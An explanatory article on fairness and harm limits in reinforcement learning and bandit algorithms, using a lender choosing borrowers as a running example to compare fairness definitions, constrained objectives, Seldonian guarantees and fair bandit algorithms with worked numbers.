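# Fairness in reinforcement learning and bandits: specifying and checking limits on harmful outcomes

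## Learning from a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, without being told which action is right. Such programs choose advertisements, set prices, assign medical treatments and screen job applicants, so many of their decisions affect people. Research on fairness in reinforcement learning studies how to limit the harm these decisions do, especially harm that falls more heavily on one sex, race or other group. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, date the start of this research to 2017 and observe that most work on fair machine learning still concerns one-shot classification, where a program sorts a set of cases once.

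One-shot classification describes some problems poorly, for example lending. A bank approves or refuses each application, sees whether the approved borrowers repay, and uses the results to judge later applicants.

### Three models of a lender

The simplest model of such a lender is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. Suppose a small lender can fund one loan a week, must pick the borrower from one of two districts, and knows nothing else about the applicants. Each district is an "arm" and each week is a round. The reward is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 otherwise. The lender sees the reward only for the arm it chose and never learns what reward the other would have given. *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (2019) uses a similar running example, in which a person chooses loans to fund,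 one after another, on a micro-lending site.

So the lender has to divide its weeks between exploration (trying a district in order to learn about it) and exploitation (lending where results look best so far). The usual score for how well it does this is regret, the reward it loses while learning, compared with the best policy. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the formula for T rounds:

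R(T) = T·μ(best) − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ(a) is the average reward of arm a, and a₁ to a_T are the arms the lender chose. If borrowers repay 90% of the time in the first district and 80% in the second, and the lender spends 30 of 100 weeks on the second, its regret is 90 − (63 + 24), or 3 repaid loans.

Better exploration lowers regret. If a lender tries each district a fixed number of times and then commits to one, its regret grows roughly as T to the power 2/3. Slivkins shows that a lender can hold regret to roughly the square root of T by alternating between the districts and dropping one as soon as the statistical evidence shows it is worse. Over 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, this reduces regret from about 460 to about 100. But the lender that alternates permanently stops lending in the second district, where four in five borrowers repay.

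A real lender also reads the application. The contextual bandit adds this information, called the context, to each round. The lender now needs a policy π, which is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each situation. Here π(x) is the probability of approving an applicant with file x. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) set the reward to 1 − c for a loan that the borrower repays, −c for a default, and 0 for a refusal, where c is the cost of lending. Approving someone who repays with probability p earns p − c on average. With c = 0.8, approving an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying earns 0.1 on average, and approving one with a 70% chance loses 0.1. A lender who knew every p and cared only about profit would approve exactly the applicants with p ≥ c.

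In a contextual bandit, today's decision doesn't affect who applies tomorrow. A Markov decision process drops that assumption. It consists of states (here, the applicant's current file), actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The lender now cares about the return, the total reward over the whole sequence. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, writes it as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

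Accounting for future returns can change the decision. Suppose an applicant has a 75% chance of repaying. With c = 0.8, approval loses 0.05 on average. But suppose a borrower who repays comes back next year with a better credit history and a 90% chance of repaying, so that the second loan earns 0.1 on average. With γ = 0.9, the expected return from approving the first loan is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.1, or about 0.02. Permanently refusing the applicant returns 0, so the lender does better by approving. A lender with γ = 0 considers only the present loan and refuses the same applicant.

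### What a classifier does not face

A classifier trains on examples labelled with the right answer, but a lender has only logged data, meaning records of past situations, the actions taken and their results. An earlier rule, called the behaviour policy, chose those actions. The data show whether an applicant repaid or defaulted only if that policy approved the loan. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

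Kilbertus and colleagues show how the behaviour policy affects which applicants appear in the labelled data. Each kind of applicant's share of the labelled records is proportional to how often such people apply, multiplied by the probability that the behaviour policy approved them. If two groups apply in equal numbers and the policy approved 90% of one and 10% of the other, nine in ten labelled records come from the first group. If it approved nobody in the second group, the lender has no labels for that group, even if many of its members would have repaid.

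Collecting more records of the same kind does not fix this. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender who starts from a faulty fixed cut-off, and fits the most profitable new cut-off rule to the resulting data, can end up with a rule that is still worse than the best one. If the old rule always refused a set of creditworthy people, the measured profit is the same whether or not the new rule accepts them, so a rule that keeps refusing them can still appear optimal. In credit scoring, treating approved borrowers as though they were the whole population is called "known good-bad". *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that this can be highly misleading, particularly for measures of fairness.

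The obvious remedy is to approve some applicants whom the current rule would refuse. But the lender must then act before it knows which actions are safe, and its mistakes harm people and lose money. This concern dates back to the bandit model's original application, the design of "ethical" medical trials, where Slivkins describes the aim as gaining useful data while keeping harm to patients low. Exploration in lending also carries legal risk. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, point out that random exploration can give two applicants with the same file different answers, or deny a loan to someone whom the model expects to repay. They think this could breach European non-discrimination law in some cases, though they leave the full legal analysis to others. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) had already listed the ethics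 of exploration as a topic that needed more work.

Refusing to explore also harms people. A group that lenders have long excluded appears less often in the records, so predictions about its members are less certain, and a cautious lender refuses them more often as a result. Lee and colleagues consider a rule that approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying, plus the margin of error, exceeds the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.8, an applicant at 0.75 ± 0.10 gets the loan and an applicant at 0.75 ± 0.02 does not. In their simulations of loan applications over ten quarters, simple exploration of this kind could improve measures of fairness without reducing profit. However, the simulated lender had the advantage of starting with the true outcome for every applicant in the first quarter.

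*Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) reports a test on actual records of 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. A contextual bandit that favoured candidates whose quality was uncertain more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected for interview, and also raised the estimated quality of the selection. Ordinary supervised learning raised estimated quality too, but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

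The lender's decisions change who applies later and how qualified they are, which the bandit models leave out. Repaying a loan can improve a borrower's credit record, and defaulting can ruin it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) studies a single step of this feedback and explicitly distinguishes it from the bandit setting. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes models in which selection at one step alters a group's qualifications at the next. It also describes models in which a group's future size depends on how many current members stay and how many newcomers arrive. A classifier trained on last year's applicants may therefore be applied to a different population this year, partly because of the lender's own decisions.

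### Fairness between groups and between individuals

Most formal definitions of fairness come from the one-shot setting, and two of them recur throughout the sequential work. Both compare groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which people judge unfair differences. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

Pr(approve | group A) = Pr(approve | group B)

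Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay:

Pr(approve | group A, would repay) = Pr(approve | group B, would repay)

To see the two diverge, imagine 100 applicants in each group. In group A 80 would repay, and in group B 50 would.

| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Approval rates (A, B) | Rates among those who would repay (A, B) |
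|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 repayers, 0 defaulters | 45 repayers, 15 defaulters | 60%, 60% | 75%, 90% |
| Second | 64 repayers, 4 defaulters | 40 repayers, 6 defaulters | 68%, 46% | 80%, 80% |

The first policy satisfies demographic parity but violates equal opportunity, and the second does the reverse. A lender who could predict repayment perfectly, and approved exactly the 80 applicants in one group and the 50 in the other who would repay, would also violate demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues count this as an objection to demographic parity, since such a lender acts on what people will actually do. They also object that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, which can easily happen when the lender has little data on one group.

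The study's own criterion, equal opportunity, costs the lender less than demographic parity. The study used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and a hypothetical lender who profits from anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit and demographic parity kept 69.8%. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3%, but among people who would not have defaulted, it made qualifying much harder for Black people than for white or Asian people. The comparison was possible because "default" meant falling 90 days behind on any account in the credit file, which is visible even for people a particular lender would have refused.

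Group criteria constrain averages, and a policy can satisfy an average while treating particular people very badly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, give the example of a firm that deliberately does business with the "wrong" members of a protected group. A lender could likewise fill its quota for group B with the applicants least likely to repay. Dwork and colleagues propose individual fairness instead, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. It needs a distance d(x, y) that measures how much two applicants differ for the purpose at hand. For a decision with two outcomes, one version of their condition reduces to

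|π(x) − π(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. A sharp cut-off violates this condition because it gives applicants just above the line a chance of 1 and those just below it a chance of 0. Approving everyone with the same probability always satisfies the condition, so a policy can satisfy it without being sensible.

Individual fairness does not guarantee equal rates between groups either. Dwork and colleagues prove that it does so only when the distributions of the two groups are close under the distance d. What individual fairness guarantees therefore depends on the choice of d, and they concede that justifying this choice is among the hardest parts of their scheme. They suggest that a regulator might impose the distance or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public and open to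 revision.

### The standard and the evidence

Gajane and colleagues note that it is easy to construct a learner with the best possible regret and unacceptable results on fairness. The lender who abandons the second district is an example. Someone has to decide separately which outcomes are unacceptable, such as unequal approval rates, creditworthy people refused, or borrowers left worse off a year later. Papers often express this standard as a constraint function g, with g(π) ≤ 0 for an acceptable policy π, as in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022). People who agree on the standard may still not have settled what evidence would show that a policy meets it.

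For example, the first policy in the table approved 60 of 100 applicants in each group, so the lender can check demographic parity from its decisions alone, before anyone repays. To check equal opportunity, the lender also needs to know that 80 people in group A and 50 in group B would have repaid. It can identify only those who got loans and repaid them, 60 in group A and 45 in group B. The approval rate among these people is 100% in both groups, so the lender measures no gap, although the true gap is 15 points. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a lender who measures equal opportunity only on accepted applicants will find a gap of zero whatever the policy.

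A lender can try to fill in the missing outcomes with predictions of who would have repaid, but this introduces a new error. Valdrighi and colleagues work out the error exactly for a simpler measure, the difference between two groups in the share of people able to repay. Each group's estimated share is off by the refusal rate multiplied by the average prediction error among the people refused. Suppose the predictor understates repayment among refused applicants by 20 points in both groups, and the lender refuses half of one group and a tenth of the other. The estimates are then 10 points too low for the first group and 2 points too low for the second, which shifts the measured gap by 8 points even though the predictor is equally wrong about both groups. The same outcomes are missing in off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's results from another's records.

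## Writing down a limit on harm

Suppose the lender wants to stop its program from pushing too many borrowers into default. A program cannot check "too many" until somebody has fixed five things:

- the quantity, such as the share of borrowers who default
- the people it covers, such as all borrowers together or each district separately
- the period, such as the whole first year or every quarter
- the comparison, which may be a fixed number such as 5%, or the default rate under the lender's present rule
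- the required certainty, such as a failure probability δ of at most 0.01

A policy can pass under one set of choices and fail under another, even when every version sounds like the same promise.

### Totals, steps and events

The most common form in reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost c(s, a), which measures the harm of taking action a in state s, and a budget ξ for the total. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it in essentially this form:

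maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γ_cᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξ

The first sum is the return and the second is the expected cumulative cost, so g(π) is that cost minus ξ. Harm has its own discount factor, γ_c. If γ_c is 0.9 per year, a default ten years from now counts about a third as much as a default today. A lender that reuses the discount factor from its profit calculation therefore gives later harm less weight, perhaps without intending to.

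A limit on a total lets harm bunch together. Say the lender makes the same number of loans each quarter, and 2%, 2%, 2% and 14% of them end in default. The year's average is 5%, which meets a 5% limit. A limit at every step rejects the same policy, because of the fourth quarter:

E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξₜ for every t

A stricter version requires c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξₜ with probability 1 at every step, so even an unlucky run must stay within the limit. A lender could meet this requirement only by refusing everyone who might default. Wachi and colleagues associate such rules with planetary exploration and medical treatment, where a single mistake may be irreversible.

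Sometimes no policy can avoid violating the limit. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, call a state feasible if some policy could respect the limit at every later step. Their method optimizes for reward in feasible states and only for smaller violations in infeasible ones. They note that a limit on expected total cost does not explicitly address violations in individual states.

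A third kind of limit concerns the probability that something bad happens at all:

Pr(at least one bad state in the sequence) ≤ ξ

Suppose a lending policy approves borrowers who each owe ten monthly payments, and 4% of them miss five payments each while the rest miss none. The probability that a borrower misses any payment is 0.04, but the expected number of missed payments per borrower is 0.2. The policy meets a limit of 0.05 on the probability but fails a limit of 0.05 on the expected number. Any policy that meets a limit on the expected number also meets the same limit on the probability, because the probability of at least one bad event is never larger than the expected number of bad events.

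Designers can use this inequality to enforce a limit on probability cautiously, with tools built for totals. For a sequence of T + 1 steps, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns 1 − ξ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −ξ/(T + 1) to each safe one, then requires the expected total to be at most 0. Without discounting, the total equals the number of unsafe steps minus ξ, so any policy that meets this requirement also meets the probability limit. But the method would reject the payment policy above, even though that policy satisfies the probability limit.

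### Comparison with a baseline, and certainty

A fixed limit needs somebody to defend the number. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, avoid this in their reinforcement learning work by comparing the new policy with the one already in use:

g(π) = E[harm under π] − E[harm under the baseline]

One way to limit harm is to require that a new rule cause no more of it than the current rule does. Suppose a program adjusts insulin doses for a person with type 1 diabetes, and the current dosing rule leads to dangerously low blood sugar on 3% of days. A new rule is acceptable if its rate is 3% or less, so nobody has to decide separately what rate is tolerable. But this comparison accepts whatever harm the current rule does. A lender whose current rule drives 20% of borrowers into default could continue at that rate unless it also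 set a fixed limit.

The last of the five choices involves a probability that is easy to confuse with the harm rate. Thomas and colleagues require

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the logged data and a(D) is the policy that the learning algorithm a returns. Only the data are random here. Suppose the limit is a 5% default rate and δ is 0.01. If 100 lenders each drew their own records from the same population and ran the algorithm, we should expect at most one of them to end up with a policy whose true default rate exceeds 5%. The other 99 may still see up to 5% of their borrowers default, and the formula puts no ceiling on the rate for the unlucky one.

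An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), contrasts this with the older "chance constraint", which limits the probability of harm under a given policy. In its basic form, a chance constraint assumes that the user knows the probabilities of the situations the policy will face. Lenders generally have only records, which may not reflect those probabilities accurately, so the algorithm also needs a limit on its own probability of failure and a statistical test to stay within it.

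### What an average hides

A lending policy can meet a 5% limit on the overall rate of harm while harming a much larger share of one group. If 18 of 900 borrowers in one group (2%) and 22 of 100 in another (22%) suffer harm, the overall rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%.

A comparison with a baseline can also miss an increase in harm to the smaller group. If this policy is the baseline, and a new policy cuts the rate of harm in the larger group to 1% but raises it in the smaller group to 30%, the number of people harmed falls from 40 to 39. The new policy passes because g is slightly below zero.

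Setting a limit for each group fixes both cases. The first constraint, g₁, is the first group's harm rate minus 0.05, g₂ is the second group's minus 0.05, and both must be at most 0. The framework of Thomas and colleagues allows any number of such constraints, each with its own δ. The failure probabilities can add up, so with δ = 0.05 for each group, the chance that the algorithm returns a policy that breaks at least one limit could be as high as 10%. The lender could instead limit the gap between the groups' harm rates, which is 20 points here. But it could close that gap by harming 22% of each group, so it would also need to limit the harm rate itself.

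### Why not just penalise harm?

Many designers subtract a penalty for harm from the reward instead of setting a limit. The program then maximises return − λ × harm, where the weight λ is the amount of return that offsets one unit of harm. This penalty is not equivalent to a constraint, as a small case shows.

Policy A has a return of 10 and a harm rate of 0.10. Policy B has a return of 6 and a harm rate of 0.02. The limit is 0.05, so only B meets it. The lender can get a higher return than B's and still meet the limit by drawing one of the two policies at random at the start of each sequence of decisions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the return of such a mixture is the average of the two policies' returns, weighted by the probability of drawing each. Expected harm averages in the same way. If p is the probability of drawing A, the harm rate is 0.10p + 0.02(1 − p),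 which reaches 0.05 at p = 0.375. The return is then 0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 6 = 7.5.

Now score the same three choices with a penalty:

| Weight λ | A | Best mixture | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |

Below 50, the program chooses A and breaks the limit. Above 50, it chooses B and gives up 1.5 of return unnecessarily. At exactly 50, every mixture scores the same, including those that break the limit, so nothing makes the program choose 0.375.

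*ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a well-chosen weight will solve the constrained problem. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic best policy, but in a constrained one, every best policy may be random. The paper notes an exception for extreme limits. In our case, a limit of 0.02 would make B the right answer, and any weight above 50 would lead to it.

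A lender might object to tossing a coin to decide which policy an applicant faces, because this raises the same legal worry as random exploration. But even without randomness, a penalty can fail to select the best policy within the limit. If we add a policy C with a return of 7 and a harm rate of 0.05, it becomes the best single policy within the limit. However, C beats A only when λ is above 60 and beats B only when λ is below about 33, so no value of λ selects it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, state the general rule that fixed weights can reach only trade-offs on the outer (convex) edge of the available set.

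One remedy is to adjust the weight while the policy runs. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, raise it when a requirement is unmet and lower it when there is slack. In the two-policy case, each round of A exceeds the limit by 0.05 and each round of B stays 0.03 below it. The weight hovers around 50, and A runs in about three rounds of every eight, which matches the 0.375 of the best mixture. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that such a process meets its requirements in the long run and comes close to the best return. But the guarantee depends on continued updating, because a lender who stops is left with either A or B alone.

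Weights are also hard to choose in practice. Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams and measured how much the average prediction error differed between women and men. With no penalty, the simplest model had a gap of 0.28 grade points that disadvantaged women. A penalty weight of 0.1 reduced the gap to 0.26, and a weight of 1.0 reduced it to 0.04. Before training, a user can understand what a limit of 0.05 grade points means but cannot tell that a weight of 0.1 will barely reduce the gap. A small weight can also have a large effect. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to reach a goal without touching lava. When the penalty was put directly into the reward, the smallest non-zero weight tested brought lava visits close to their minimum.

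Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed and moving weights on a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. With a moving weight, 15 of 20 step sizes hit it, and accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They concede that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked.

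I find the point about accountability more important than the one about tuning. Raising a limit from 5% to 8% is a visible change that somebody must defend, while lowering a weight from 50 to 40 can pass for routine adjustment.

Ramirez and colleagues still recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold, where a hard limit would be more precise than the problem justifies. They also acknowledge that a constraint met on the training data may fail on new cases, although penalties share that problem. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) applies penalties to whole histories. It adds the harm accumulated so far to the state and penalises histories that exceed a budget. A large enough penalty guarantees that the probability of exceeding the budget stays below a chosen level, but the designer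 still has to work out how large the penalty must be.

When there are several harms, a designer can rank them instead of deciding how much of one to accept in return for less of another. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that must first avoid collisions, then obey traffic rules, and only then save fuel or improve comfort. But under a strict ranking, even the slightest gain on the first item outweighs any loss on the second.

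### Stating a limit without computing it

Every formula so far contains an expectation or probability that the user doesn't know. A doctor, for example, cannot say how often a given insulin rule would cause low blood sugar in a given patient, so cannot calculate g for even one policy. Thomas and colleagues argue that the user should only have to define the harm, and the algorithm's designer should be responsible for estimating it. They call algorithms built this way "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

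The simplest way to define a harm is to point at it. A history H is the record of one run of decisions and results, such as one day of insulin doses and blood sugar readings. The user sets r′(H) = −1 if something bad happened and r′(H) = 0 otherwise. Harm is −r′(H), so its average is the probability of a bad history, and the baseline formula becomes

g(π) = Pr(bad history under π) − Pr(bad history under the baseline)

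The UMass research group's *AI Safety* page describes a medical researcher who marks blood sugar traces that fall below the threshold for hypoglycaemia. The researcher doesn't need to know which pump settings cause the falls. But a yes-or-no label treats a brief dip the same as a coma. In their diabetes experiment, Thomas and colleagues instead used a graded score with much larger penalties for dangerous lows.

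Harms that concern groups need more than labels on single histories. Here the user combines measurable quantities with arithmetic operators. With FN for the false negative rate, the share of people who would succeed but whom the program predicts will fail, a user can type

|FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1

and the program moves 0.1 to the left to get g. The choice of operator matters. The Seldonian ML tutorial site lists a rule that the difference between men's and women's rates of positive decisions be at most 0.2, and another that the smaller rate divided by the larger be at least 0.8. Rates of 50% and 35% pass the first and fail the second. For people who prefer not to type formulas, the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Interface GUI documentation* describes a screen on which users drag blocks into place and enter a δ for each constraint.

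To check a new expression, the program can calculate a range for each basic quantity and combine the ranges. Suppose the range is 0.10 to 0.14 for the men's rate and 0.17 to 0.21 for the women's. The difference could be as large as 0.11, so the program cannot confirm that it stays within a limit of 0.1. If the program cannot confirm that any policy meets the limit, it returns "no solution found". It also returns this when a user asks for something impossible, such as a combination of fairness definitions that no policy can satisfy.

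In *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019) extended user-written fairness definitions to contextual bandits and tested them on loan approval, among other tasks. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that their search method and strict guarantee scale poorly to large data sets and may greatly reduce performance. Lenders also have a more basic problem with selective labels. They can write a limit on FN[male], the false negative rate for men, but they can't measure that rate because they don't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

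### Harms that nobody listed

Nobody can list every harm in advance, an objection that Thomas and colleagues accept. They write that their framework does not address "the problem of avoiding undesirable behavior that the user never considered", and offer it only for harms that users can recognise but have had no good way to rule out.

That reply is honest, and it narrows the guarantee a great deal. The 2017 paper shows how easily an unlisted harm can arise. In a simulation, a program learned to predict job applicants' aptitude from résumé quality. The applicants came from two equally large groups, the program never saw which group an applicant belonged to, and the data contained no bias. Yet over 10,000 repetitions the average prediction error differed between the groups by 0.67, on a scale that mostly ran from −3 to 3. Minimising squared error makes a program overrate weak applicants and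 underrate strong ones, and one group had more weak applicants. More data would not have helped. An employer who had written a limit on some other harm could have received the same skewed predictions while the guarantee still held.

Labelling helps somewhat, because a person reading histories may mark one as bad without already having a category for the harm. But the old policy produced those histories, so they may contain no examples of a harm that was rare under the old policy and would be common under the new one.

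Another partial protection is to limit how much the policy changes. Keswani and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both restrict how far the new policy's action probabilities may depart from those of the behaviour policy, mainly because estimates become unreliable for unfamiliar actions. The restriction also helps protect against harms that nobody specified, since a policy that nearly always acts as the old one did will produce nearly the same histories, with nearly the same rate of every kind of event. But it does nothing about harms that the old policy already causes, and small differences can add up over a long sequence. A restriction tight enough to be reassuring also blocks most improvements.

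## Fairness in how choices are made

A lender can stay within every limit on defaults and still choose unfairly, for example by no longer lending in the second of the two districts. Researchers have proposed several rules for making choices fairly, and most work on bandits concerns three of them.

The merit rule never lets a worse option have a higher chance of selection than a better one. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) introduced the rule and defined an option's merit as its expected reward. In the paper's main model, each arm is a group. One applicant from each group applies for a loan in every round, and the lender funds one of them. The rule prevents the lender from favoring weaker applicants over stronger ones while it is still unsure which are stronger, but it doesn't compare people who apply in different rounds.

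Similar treatment applies Dwork and colleagues' idea of individual fairness to bandits. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits the difference between two applicants' chances to L times the distance between their files, so a smaller L makes the rule stricter. The rule protects people who would otherwise fall just below a cut-off, and it covers everyone who might apply.

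A minimum share guarantees each option a fixed fraction of the rounds, whatever its results. This prevents the learner from abandoning an option, which matters most when the options are people. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (2019) notes that an ordinary learner eventually almost stops using many of the options that look bad. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (2019) requires the guaranteed share of each of k options to be below 1/k, on the view that promising any option more than an equal share is itself unfair.

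### Where the rules conflict

A lender who picks at random, with equal chances for everyone, satisfies all three rules, so it is always possible to follow them together. But when the lender tries to do better than random, a way of choosing that satisfies one rule can break another.

The two districts have repayment rates of 90% and 80%. Under the merit rule, the lender can drop the weaker district once it is sure which one that is. A minimum share of one quarter prevents this, so the lender loses 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 repaid loans a week for as long as it operates. Over 10,000 weeks that comes to 250 loans, so regret in the usual sense grows in proportion to time. *Achieving Fairness in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, instead uses a measure of regret that takes the guaranteed shares into account. On that measure,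 its algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of time.

Whether a lender keeps the merit rule also depends on how it delivers the share. The method in the paper on human teammates reserves time slots for each arm. With two arms and a share of one quarter, for example, arm 1 always gets the first slot of a block and arm 2 always gets the third. In the week reserved for the weaker district, that district's chance of being chosen is 100%, which breaks the merit rule. A lender who instead drew the district at random each week, with a 75% chance for the stronger district and 25% for the weaker one, would keep the merit rule and deliver the share on average.

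The merit rule and similar treatment each allow some choices that the other forbids. If two applicants with nearly identical files have an 81% and an 80% chance of repaying, the merit rule allows the lender to fund the stronger one every time, which violates similar treatment. Similar treatment allows the lender to favour one of two equally creditworthy applicants if their files are very different, but the merit rule forbids this. Joseph and colleagues give a reason to expect applicants with different files to be equally strong. A college might sensibly put less weight on test scores in a wealthy population that hires tutors, so applicants with different scores can have the same prospects.

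Some researchers prefer a compromise between merit and minimum shares, in which each option's chance of being chosen is proportional to its merit. If merit is the repayment rate, the two districts get about 53% and 47% of the loans. According to a summary in *Fair Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2024), the accumulated gap between the shares options deserve and the shares they get can grow as slowly as the square root of time, but only if every option's merit exceeds a known positive floor and small changes in reward make only small changes in merit. If either condition fails, the gap can grow in proportion to time. Under this proportional rule, a purely random choice is no longer fair. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026), which studies choosing several arms at once, found in experiments that equal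 selection gave the best arms too little and the worst too much.

### Chained confidence intervals

The merit rule looks free, because the best policy already satisfies it. A lender who knew every repayment rate would always fund the best option, and nobody worse would ever come ahead. Joseph and colleagues show that the cost arises in learning. Their formal rule, called δ-fairness, requires that with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every pair of options i and j,

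πᵢ > πⱼ only if μᵢ > μⱼ

where πᵢ is the current chance of choosing option i and μᵢ is its true average reward. If two options are equally good, neither may have the higher chance, so their chances must be equal. A learner that can't yet rule out a tie therefore has to treat the two options alike.

Their algorithm for the bandit without contexts works as follows.

1. Give every option a confidence interval for its average reward, starting at [0, 1].
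2. Link any two options whose intervals overlap, and treat options as chained if a series of links connects them.
3. Find the option with the highest upper end. Keep the options chained to it and drop the rest for good.
4. Choose among the remaining options with equal probability, observe the reward, and update that option's interval.

Suppose a lender has three options, with these intervals:

| Option | Interval | Overlaps with |
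|---|---|---|
| A | [0.2, 0.5] | B |
| B | [0.4, 0.7] | A and C |
| C | [0.6, 0.9] | B |

If the intervals are right, A is worse than C, because A's average is at most 0.5 and C's is at least 0.6. Yet the lender must choose A, B and C a third of the time each. A and B might both have an average of 0.45, and B and C might both have an average of 0.65, so B must have the same chance of being chosen as A and the same chance as C. A and C must therefore have equal chances. If the true averages are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, the lender loses 0.2 per round on average compared with always choosing C.

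More data about B can break the chain. If B's interval shrinks to [0.52, 0.68], A's interval no longer overlaps it, so the lender drops A and divides its choices between B and C. If B's interval shrinks to [0.4, 0.58] instead, C's interval overlaps no other, and the lender chooses C in every later round.

Narrow intervals take time. After n trials of an option, in round t, the algorithm sets the half-width to

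√( ln((3.14·t)² / 3δ) / 2n )

With δ = 0.01, intervals as wide as those in the table need about 450 trials of each option, or some 1,350 rounds.

### The price of many options

For k options and T rounds, Joseph and colleagues prove that the algorithm's regret is at most of the order

√( k³ · T · ln(Tk/δ) )

provided δ is below 1/√T. The k³ matters most. Leaving out constants and logarithms, average regret per round starts to fall well below its maximum only after about k³ rounds, compared with about k rounds for ordinary learning algorithms. A lender who chooses among ten districts once a week would wait about 1,000 weeks, or 19 years, instead of ten weeks.

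In the worst case, any fair algorithm needs on the order of k³ rounds before it can do better than choosing at random among k options. The proof uses possible mean rewards spaced 1/(3k) apart. Each option's mean is one of two neighbouring values with equal probability, and adjacent options have the same mean with probability 1/4. A fair learner must treat adjacent options alike until it can rule out a tie, which takes on the order of k² observations of an option. Until then, it must spread its choices evenly over all k options, so it needs on the order of k³ rounds. Random choice earns roughly 1/2 per round here, while the best option earns at least 2/3, so the learner loses a constant amount in each of those rounds.

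The argument depends on having many closely spaced options. A lender with two districts, or with a few that differ widely, loses much less.

When applicants bring files, the performance lost by requiring fairness depends on how hard it is to become certain about each file. Joseph and colleagues measure this difficulty using "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. For each new case, a KWIK learner must either predict the answer to within a small error ε or output "I don't know". It receives the true result only after an "I don't know", and its quality is measured by the maximum number of times it may have to give that output.

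A lender can choose fairly by running one KWIK learner per group. If any learner outputs "I don't know" about its applicant, the lender picks at random from all the applicants. Otherwise, it extends each prediction by ε in both directions to form an interval, then chains the intervals as before.

The conversion also works in reverse. We can estimate an applicant's value by comparing the applicant with imaginary rivals whose values are 0, ε, 2ε, and so on up to 1. A fair lender can favour only the better of the two, so the point where its preference switches brackets the applicant's value. If the lender is indifferent over two or more rival values, the procedure should output "I don't know". A fair lender with low regret must therefore already contain good estimates of how the applicants it could choose would perform.

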